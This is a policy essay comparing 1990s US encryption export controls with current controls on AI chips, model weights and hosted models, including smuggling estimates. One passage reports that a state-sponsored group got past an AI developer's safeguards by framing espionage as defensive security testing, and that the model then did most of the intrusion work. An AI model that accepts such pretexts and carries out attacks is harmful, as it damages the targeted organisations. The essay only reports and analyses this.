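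Controls that reach mainly ordinary users may still have some intelligence value. A careful target may have careless suppliers, relatives or junior staff whose messages can reveal a good deal. But this is a different benefit from stopping terrorists or foreign armies from using encryption, and it comes from weakening the protection of many people who are of no interest to intelligence agencies.

### What would people have used without the controls?

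Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the foreign traffic that American agencies intercepted was unencrypted. But Americans hardly used encryption either, though no law stopped them. The National Research Council's *Policy Options for the Future* (1996) notes that methods stronger than DES were well known and legal in the United States, yet only DES came anywhere near common use. Many foreigners would presumably not have bothered to encrypt even without the controls. The report says that indifference and export controls probably both played a part, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

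But the controls also affected what Americans could easily buy. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have reduced the speed and volume of encryption sales within the United States. Low use at home could therefore be partly an effect of the controls, in which case comparing Americans with foreigners understates the controls' effect.

### Evidence from web servers

Anyone can connect to a web server and see which encryption methods it accepts, so researchers can measure the use of encryption as well as its supply. Since 1996, Netcraft, a British internet company, has surveyed servers that use SSL. SSL, now succeeded by TLS, is a set of rules that browsers and websites follow to agree on keys and encrypt what they send each other.

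While the export limits still applied, Netcraft found that about one in three sites run by companies outside the United States could use 128-bit encryption. InternetNews' *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions* reported this as a sign that the rules had done little to inconvenience foreign businesses. But about two in three of these sites could not use it, which suggests that the rules had some effect.

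In January 2000, the month the government lifted most of the limits, more than 40 per cent of sites outside the United States offered only weak encryption, according to Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*. In a later survey the share among all sites was about 0.2 per cent. The engineer Eric Murray tested 8,081 servers in 2000 and found that about a third supported only weak methods. In 2005 and 2006, fewer than 5 per cent of servers in a sample of 19,429 were weak by the same standard. (Murray's figure for insecure servers was 38 per cent, but that includes some whose only fault was an expired or self-issued certificate.)

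The timing suggests that the controls mattered but does not prove it. Companies would have replaced many old servers in those years anyway. Some of the foreign sites that still used weak encryption in January 2000 could have upgraded earlier, because the government had let online merchants in many countries buy stronger products since the end of 1998.

A comparison between countries is more informative. Netcraft's *Crypto regulations cast long shadow* gives the share of secure sites with public keys short enough to be potentially vulnerable. Leyden (2002) dates the survey to March 2002, two years after the rules changed.

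| Country | Sites with short keys |
|---|---|
| Canada | 13.5% |
| United States | 15.1% |
| United Kingdom | 26.5% |
| Spain | 31.9% |
| France | 41.1% |

American companies could generally sell encryption for use in Canada without a licence, so Canadians had the same products as Americans, and Canada did slightly better than the United States. We would expect Canada to fall between the United States and Europe if the gap between them came only from Americans' greater experience with online business. France is less informative because French law had restricted encryption too. The controls can account for at most part of the British figure, since about 15 per cent of American sites used short keys even though no export rule required them to.

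The gap lasted partly because users could not see it. As Netcraft pointed out, browsers of the time showed the same lock symbol for weak and strong encryption, so customers had no reason to complain and site owners had little reason to upgrade.

For years after 2000, most web pages were sent without encryption. By 2014 about half of web traffic used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, according to a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Telefónica and the Polytechnic of Turin, cited in ePanorama's *Why isn't the Web using it HTTPS always?* Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that HTTPS protected most page visits, but only because a minority of sites, the popular ones, used it. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) describes long efforts by engineers and browser makers to spread HTTPS through outreach, better tools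 and changes to browsers.

Encryption did not reach half of web traffic until fourteen years after most key-length limits ended, so export controls cannot explain such a long delay. They seem to have had more effect on the strength of encryption than on the number of sites that used it.

### Weaker products at home

The export rules also changed what companies offered Americans. Netscape gave away one version of its browser over the internet and sold another in a box. Foreigners could download the free version, so Netscape limited it to encryption weak enough to export. The boxed version normally used 128-bit keys when an American customer connected to an American server. But downloading was so much easier that far more Americans had the weak version. Microsoft shipped version 4 of Windows NT, its operating system for businesses, with 40-bit encryption in every country. Americans could replace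 this with stronger encryption, but the National Research Council's committee expected that many would not.

A company could have made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. Writing the second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two versions for years cost much more, especially if the program ran on dozens of kinds of computer. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so few were willing to build a product for the home market alone. The committee concluded that the controls pushed large vendors towards a "lowest common denominator" that they could sell everywhere.

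Weak encryption abroad could also hurt Americans, because a spy looking for a company's secrets will try the least protected office. The committee heard about a large multinational with customer-support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had hampered the use of encryption there. A Chinese company owned the site, so it did not qualify for the government's informal exception for American-controlled firms.

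Uncertainty about licensing was hardest on small companies. Large companies had lawyers and contacts in Washington, and new firms without either were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, even the exempt ones that checked users' identities. Another was reluctant to build its software from separate modules, a common way to make programs easier to maintain, because reviewers might worry that a foreign customer would replace a weak encryption module with a strong one. Travellers also needed a temporary export licence to take an encryption product abroad for their own use. The government promised in February 1994 to drop this requirement but took two years to do so.

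The controls gave foreign competitors a selling point. Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, advertised long keys and no back doors, and Germany's Utimaco promised that no national key-escrow rule could weaken its products. In 1998, the Commerce Department's advisory committee reported that foreign governments and local security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door. The claim was false, but the U.S. government's years of campaigning for key escrow had made it believable. Vermeer lists a lasting loss of trust in the government, especially the NSA, among the policy's results.

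The industry's disputed estimates of lost sales include none of these harms, and nobody has produced a convincing estimate of their total. Companies rarely report stolen secrets, and there is little record of the features that programmers decided not to build.

### Export-grade encryption after the controls

The most lasting technical damage came from weak modes that engineers wrote into internet standards. According to the timeline in the lecture slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, Netscape developed SSL in 1995 and TLS became a standard in 1999, both before the government lifted most of its limits. American servers had to work with foreign customers' weaker browsers, so the designers included "export-grade" modes alongside the strong ones.

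These modes had two weaknesses. The 1992 agreement on mass-market software limited the keys that encrypt a message to 40 bits, and the public keys that protect those message keys to 512 bits. The two lengths are not comparable, because an attacker can break these public keys by splitting a large number into its prime factors, which takes far fewer steps than trying every possible key of that length. By 2002 Nicko van Someren, a British cryptographer, could break a 512-bit key in about six weeks with ordinary office computers. By 2015 researchers could do it in a few hours on rented machines.

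After January 2000 hardly anyone needed the export-grade modes, but in 2005 and 2006 more than 90 per cent of servers still accepted them. Disabling them might have shut out customers with old browsers, and leaving them on seemed harmless because modern programs would normally choose something stronger.

In 2015 researchers announced two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that could make connections between up-to-date programs fall back on export-grade keys. FREAK depended on mistakes in browsers and other widely used software, while Logjam came from a weakness in TLS itself. When the researchers disclosed FREAK in March, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the weak keys. Logjam, disclosed in May, affected about 8 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. Many of the visitors at risk were Americans, whom the export rules were not meant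 to affect.

These modes existed because of the controls, but the controls were only partly to blame for what happened in 2015. Programmers and server operators had had fifteen years to remove the modes. Still, such neglect is common enough that a government should expect that a weak setting meant to be temporary may stay in products long after the rule has gone.

Something similar happened to TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s that police, emergency services, and railway and power grid operators use in many countries. In 2023 Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, revealed that TEA1, one of TETRA's encryption methods, cut an 80-bit key down to 32 bits. There are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit keys, so a machine testing a million a second can try them all in 72 minutes. Vermeer links the flaw to export-grade cryptography, and ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard,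 said that export rules had determined the strength of the encryption. Because ETSI had kept the method secret, buyers could not easily discover that their radios were far less secure than the key length suggested. European rules were mainly at fault, so the problem of weak export versions was not limited to the United States.

### Who was affected, and how

The claim that the controls failed is right about some targets and wrong about others:

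| | Denied strong encryption? | Delayed? | Made it harder to get? | Gave the US government information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major states | No | Hardly | Hardly | Little |
| Small, determined groups | No | Briefly, if they lacked skill | Somewhat | Little |
| Casual users and most foreign companies | Only for a time | Yes, probably by several years | Yes | Yes, about the American products they used |

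The National Research Council expected rich governments and large corporations to develop their own encryption more often than poor governments and small firms, which had to rely on what they could buy. A poor country's foreign ministry may have had weaker encryption for years because of the American rules, though public evidence does not show how many did.

Determined groups could use PGP for free from 1991, but they needed someone who could install it properly, and everyone they wrote to had to use it too. These were real obstacles for a loose network of people with little training, though they came more from the program's inconvenience than from the law. The controls hindered such people mainly by keeping easier-to-use strong encryption out of the products they already had.

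The controls caused a limited delay for casual users. Americans could buy a browser with 128-bit encryption by early 1996, while most foreigners had to wait until 2000 to get the same strength from an American company, a delay of about four years plus the time site owners took to upgrade. Much of the web traffic encrypted in those years was payments and other dealings with businesses, which the government itself came to regard as worth protecting.

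Through licensing, officials also learned how American products worked, sometimes down to the source code. They could learn much less about foreign products, so this knowledge became less useful with every customer who switched to a foreign company like Brokat.

The benefit of the controls is hard to judge because what American agencies read during the years of delay is largely secret. Even the National Research Council's committee, which advised against abolishing the controls immediately, expected it to become steadily harder to keep them as effective as they were in 1996.

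## How far is AI like cryptography?

The lesson people usually draw from the cryptography controls, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, is that export controls struggle against software, because anyone can copy and share it for almost nothing. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Encryption software is information, and so is an AI model.
2. People can copy information at almost no cost.
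3. Foreigners already have an equivalent, or can make one.
4. Export rules bind mainly the people who obey the law.
5. Controls on AI will therefore fail, as the controls on encryption did.

Woodward and Rogoyski's conclusion that the controls "failed" is too strong even for encryption. Vermeer thinks they very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users still got it. The surveys of web servers fit Vermeer's account better. If AI were exactly like encryption, we would expect controls to delay ordinary users by a few years and barely hinder determined ones. That would be a poor result, because governments fear determined users most.

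### Copying a chip, a file and a service

The source code for RSA is so short that protesters against the encryption controls printed it on T-shirts. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan show one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay against restricting AI.

Model weights are far bigger than encryption programs, but they are still easy to copy. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fit on a single 2.8-terabyte hard disk or larger. Running the model is much harder than running PGP, which worked on an ordinary personal computer. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors linked together, so most people who download the file would have to rent machines in a data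 centre to use it.

Smaller models are more like encryption. The Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, includes compressed versions that people can run on their own computers (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A government has no more control over someone who has downloaded one of these than it had over a PGP user.

Chips are physical goods, not information. A spy can steal a chip's design, but making the chip takes factories that very few companies can build or equip. Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML leads in the machines that print the circuits. Encryption ran on the same computers as other software, so a licence rule for its hardware would have covered the whole computer industry.

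Officials also know how to control shipments. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which criticises compute-based rules, points out that agencies can set a threshold, license whatever exceeds it and inspect the infrastructure afterwards. The danger is that agencies will keep controlling compute because it suits their procedures, even where it is a poor measure of what a model can do.

The developer of a hosted model can shut off access to it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans. Philip Zimmermann could not have switched off the copies of PGP that people already had. The Commerce Department's order restricted access to a running service,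 whereas Cold War export controls, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, restricted machines and blueprints.

### Equivalents abroad

The most advanced AI models require billions of dollars of equipment, whereas a graduate student could write an encryption program in four pages. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and that a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. By contrast, Hoffman and colleagues found foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999.

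This concentration helps a government restrict small states or criminal groups. It helps the United States much less against China, the other leading producer and the main target of American chip controls. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, within one generation of the leading American models, and that Moonshot published its weights eleven days after announcing it.

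Customers are also using the Chinese models. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024, and about 61 per cent of the usage among its top models in 2026. Developers may be choosing them on price, so the figures are not evidence that the Chinese models are as good as their competitors. Still, foreign models are already widely used, so in this respect controls on model weights start from a weaker position than encryption controls did in 1996, when foreign companies offered ordinary users little.

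Matching a given capability also keeps getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a current model with an eighth of the compute in two years and a sixty-fourth in four, even without better chips.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into AI chips, responds to this by arguing that developers with more compute benefit from the better methods too, so they are likely to stay ahead and can use their more capable models to prepare defences. The paper also argues that training across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, so governments can concentrate on data centres. This is a good argument for controls that protect a lead, but a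 much weaker one for controls meant to keep a particular capability, such as help with making a pathogen, away from everyone permanently.

### Who obeys the rules?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement. That is true of someone who already has a published model. A chip smuggler also ignores the law, but still has to find a seller, falsify shipping papers and house the machines somewhere with enough electricity, and the police might notice any of these steps.

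For a hosted model, the law binds the developer, which has an office and assets that a court can reach. The developer's checks then apply to all customers, honest or not, but they are far from perfect. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group with ordinary commercial accounts had used the company's coding system for espionage against about thirty organisations. The group got past the checks by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

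Bans can also push ordinary people to use AI where nobody can monitor them. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools their organisation prohibited. That figure includes suspected use, and a company rule carries less weight than a criminal law. Still, most of these people were employees trying to get their work done, and many would presumably ignore a government ban on a useful model too.

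| | Encryption software | AI chips | Published weights | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | Almost nothing | The price of a chip | Almost nothing | Customers get no copy |
| What the user needs | Any computer | A data centre, for large jobs | From a home computer to dozens of chips | An account |
| Equivalents abroad | Many by 1999 | Mostly weaker ones | Yes, especially from China | Yes, especially from China |
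| Can the supplier take it back? | No | No, but it can stop selling | No | Yes |
| Can the supplier see the use? | No | Hardly | No | Yes, mostly |

### Hiding an attack and carrying one out

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, for example by hiding a criminal's plans from the police, whereas an AI model can carry out part of the crime. In the espionage campaign, the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. These figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified them.

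But defenders need the same abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They became a standard defensive tool, partly because a company testing its own software can see more of it than an outsider can.

AI may not help defenders as fuzzers did. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that AI could temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. The comparison is even weaker for biology. A software company can send customers a fix over the internet, but nobody can do that for a population exposed to a new virus.

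Vermeer thinks the national security risks from the spread of encryption were probably smaller than those now discussed for AI. If so, even a control that some people get around may be worth having. Stopping six in ten users from encrypting their messages would have let intelligence agencies read what those six wrote. If ten groups a year would try to start an engineered epidemic, stopping six could save a great many lives, but relying on that control alone would be reckless because the other four could still attack.

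### Experts and customers

AI research has been about as open as academic cryptography was after 1976. Narayanan and Kapoor say many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods. Woodward and Rogoyski think controls can become largely ineffective over time as people who know how to build AI systems migrate. Employees of the leading companies know things that have not been published, but that knowledge would be of little use unless a new employer gave them a great deal of compute.

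AI developers were also selling to the public before the government tried to control access to their models, whereas encryption had few customers when the NSA first tried to restrain academic cryptographers. Any control on AI models therefore meets organised commercial opposition from the start.

### Other precedents

Vermeer compares four technologies on whether they carry security or safety risks, are dual-use, are expensive to compete in, and depend on physical things that a government can control. Nuclear technology meets all four conditions. Encryption is risky and dual-use, but it is cheap to develop and doesn't depend on anything physical that a government can control. The internet relies on physical equipment, but its inventors saw no obvious danger to human safety, and governments could leave most of its rules to engineers. Genetic engineering in the 1970s carried risks and involved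 physical materials such as cell cultures.

The nuclear case shows how far a physical bottleneck can limit the spread of a technology. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Governments tried to keep the designs secret but put most of their effort into watching fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

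Geneticists limited risky research for a while without such a bottleneck. In the 1970s they voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to resume safely. This self-restraint worked because the field was small and its members broadly agreed on the danger. AI researchers do not broadly agree on the danger of AI, and in 2023 many people who had signed a public call to pause AI development ignored it.

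Vermeer's advice depends on how dangerous AI is and what it takes to build. If dangerous AI needs large resources and controllable equipment, the nuclear precedent may be useful. If the risks are small, governments can follow the example of the internet. If AI is both dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer suggests learning from genetic engineering and warns against aggressive controls like those on encryption. Vermeer also advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that "substantially depends on controlling the distribution of nonphysical assets", including model weights, and of any policy that sets national security against the economy.

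Vermeer treats these as possible futures, but a single model can move from one to another. Training it takes scarce chips and a great deal of money, as in the nuclear case. Once the developer publishes the weights, the model spreads like encryption software. The nuclear comparison is also limited because every new bomb needs more fissile material, whereas a developer can copy a trained model without training it again. Chip controls can therefore keep a country from making an advanced model without stopping it from downloading one.

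Satellite navigation is a better precedent for hosted models, because the owner keeps control of the satellites. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe paid for Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

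Fear of being cut off was probably not the only motive, since a large military power might want its own system anyway. But the June 2026 order provoked a similar reaction. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model, but they can download a Chinese one, so the threat of losing access may send customers to existing rivals much sooner than it produces new ones.

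### The case against control

Sceptics also have objections that don't depend on leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls "a modest intervention", but think they do little to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available, because public models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To prevent that, a government would also have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of control where they would stop. Nuclear weapons needed only one system of control, whereas new digital technologies will keep arriving, and each could bring demands for more government power.

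The history of cryptography controls gives some support to the worry that restrictions will escalate, because officials first limited key lengths and then promoted key escrow. But escrow failed, so escalation isn't certain.

A second objection is that if a country's safety depends on a few companies keeping their models private, one stolen file or cheaper training method could undo it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many applications rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes all the applications that use it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that controls could also concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems. According to the International Center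 for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future*, managing AI is coming to look more like fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation. Banks prevent fraud by watching transactions and making theft harder, rather than by trying to keep computers away from thieves.

These are good reasons not to rely on control alone, but they do not show that it is useless. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even if a restriction fails, "it fails slowly", and a country that loses access during a period of rapid progress suffers real harm in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. The disagreement is largely about whether a delay of a few months justifies the drawbacks of restriction, and whether anybody will use the time to strengthen defences. The sceptics want governments to invest heavily in hospitals, power grids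 and other weak points, but they admit that the American government has been bad at this kind of work.

### What the comparison predicts

If AI differs from encryption in these ways, the controls ought to succeed and fail in different places:

- Chip controls will reduce how much compute their targets get, and leaks will take the form of smuggled goods, rented machines and weaker substitutes. If Chinese developers turn out to have as much compute as they would have bought freely, the physical difference matters less than it appears to.
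- Governments will be able to help protect weights that a developer keeps private. They will not be able to recall a published file, and American rules will do little about files that Chinese companies publish.
- Restrictions on hosted models will take effect within days and will catch many innocent customers. Determined users will borrow identities or switch to open-weight models.
- Companies will win exemptions for their largest markets, as banks and online merchants did, and foreign governments will pay for alternatives even while they still have access.
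- Restrictions will buy months more often than years. They will buy the least time for dangerous capabilities that fit into small models, because anyone who gets the file can run it at home.

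## Can governments control the chips?

Governments can control AI chips mainly because few companies can make them. Each chip combines a logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that feeds it data. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, relies on TSMC for the dies and on a few suppliers, including South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, for the memory. A country that wants to build its own chips needs both parts, so other governments can hinder it by cutting off its supply of either one.

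The finished chips are also few enough to count. The research group Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales at 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 5.9 million in 2026. Five American companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so most of the chips go to buyers who are easy to find.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to fissile material and argues that governments should know where the powerful ones are and keep them from terrorists and small rogue states. But a bomb-maker has to possess the uranium, while chips can be used remotely, so an engineer in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia.

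### What the rules measure

The United States put Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips, on a list of restricted customers in 2019. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to all buyers in China, based on the chips' performance.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The processing power score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

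Nvidia's A100 was just over the threshold for processing power and exactly at the threshold for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia lowered the exchange speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processing power the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the exchange speed threshold and added one for processing power per square millimetre, which covered smaller chips that were powerful for their size.

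Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the new rule's threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H20 was weak for training models but good for running finished ones, because its memory was faster than the H100's. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory again to produce each word of an answer, so fast memory helps a great deal. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), before Commerce required a licence for the H20 as well in April 2025.

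Nvidia's published specifications show what it gave up each time:

| Chip | Processing power | Exchange speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Position for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free to sell until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.4 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free to sell until April 2025 |
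| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

Software companies had cut their keys to 40 bits to satisfy an earlier rule, which weakened everything their programs encrypted. A chip company, by contrast, could choose which ability to reduce, and it reduced the one that the chip rule measured.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control advanced chip sales worldwide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a scheme with three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost nothing, and most other countries faced a cap of 50,000 advanced chips unless buyers met demanding security conditions. Within four months the new administration announced it would rescind the scheme.

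BIS also loosened the rule for China after commercial bargaining. Since January 2026 it has considered licences case by case for chips up to the level of the H200, which has more than three times the processing power that triggered the 2022 rule. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, says this change could allow exports of up to a million chips. It does not cover Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips. BIS attached conditions to the H200 licences, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that officials will find it difficult to audit compliance once the chips are in China.

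By December 2026 the United States was tightening its policy again. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes measures that include a new interim rule from BIS, with more legislation on the way.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had taken the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI averaged two calculations to reach these figures.

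Epoch AI estimated that about 530,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. It started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. That rate alone would imply a total of about 1.1 million, but Epoch AI also allowed for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

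The other calculation starts with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. In 2024, reporters from two American newspapers each found between 70 and 100 sellers. Some had a few dozen chips, and one described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI multiplied a range of dealer numbers by a range of yearly sales per dealer, then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The result was about 700,000 chips.

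The two results agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, and the dealer calculation uses an earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, which put smuggling in 2024 at around 140,000 chips. The detection rate matters most and is close to a guess. If investigators catch only 10 per cent of smuggling, rather than 80 per cent, smuggling may have supplied more of China's compute than legal channels did.

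Customs records provide a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two customs services can classify the same goods differently, but $3.2 billion is a large gap to explain that way.

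Nanos and colleagues estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At 130–180 megawatts per 100,000 chips, that is roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million chips, towards the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. The Justice Department has indicted several Supermicro employees and accuses them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. According to Epoch AI's summary, prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, though they seem to believe that at least half of the total did. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations. Other cases are much smaller. A plea agreement in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s, and prosecutors allege that a company called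 ALX Solutions diverted about 1,600.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to track chips even when the manufacturer inspects the sites itself. Between 2023 and November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but investigators have not publicly established where they are.

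Some restricted chips appear in records inside China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace the chips' likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asian countries.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its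 safeguards. Smuggling could occur even if Nvidia complied, because a company can check its customers properly and still lose track of chips they resell.

The authorities also tend to discover smuggling after the chips have gone. An arrest does not bring the chips back, but it can expose a dealer's earlier sales, which is partly why Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling.

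### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. It can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, send its data over the internet, train a model there and download the weights. In April 2026 Epoch AI described this as generally legal, as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and the work did not serve a prohibited end use.

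Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought its Nvidia servers to rent them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. He estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts both the chips inside China and those that Chinese companies can rent.

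At the December hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. "This cannot be tolerated," he said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to rented access to chips.

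Renting chips to Chinese developers has one advantage for the United States over selling them, because the operator can close an account at any time, while the United States can't switch off a chip that is already in China. But the operator has to know who the customer is, and a Chinese developer can rent through a subsidiary or a friendly company in another country. A complete ban would also send some customers to smugglers and to Huawei.

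### What the controls did to Chinese AI

China has much less compute than the United States. According to Epoch AI, about 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

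Smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates is far too small to fill this gap. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to 23 million H100s. At that rate, it would take the company about ten and a half days to match everything smuggled up to the end of 2025.

Chinese production is growing from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 1.5 million chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

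Part of that production depends on foreign components. When engineers took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Export controls also keep China from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI does not expect a Chinese replacement until after 2030.

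Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. One of its systems joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack joins 72. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said such methods mean there is "no need to worry" about the American restrictions. Huawei's potential customers seem less confident. TechCentral observes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have spent billions stockpiling Nvidia chips.

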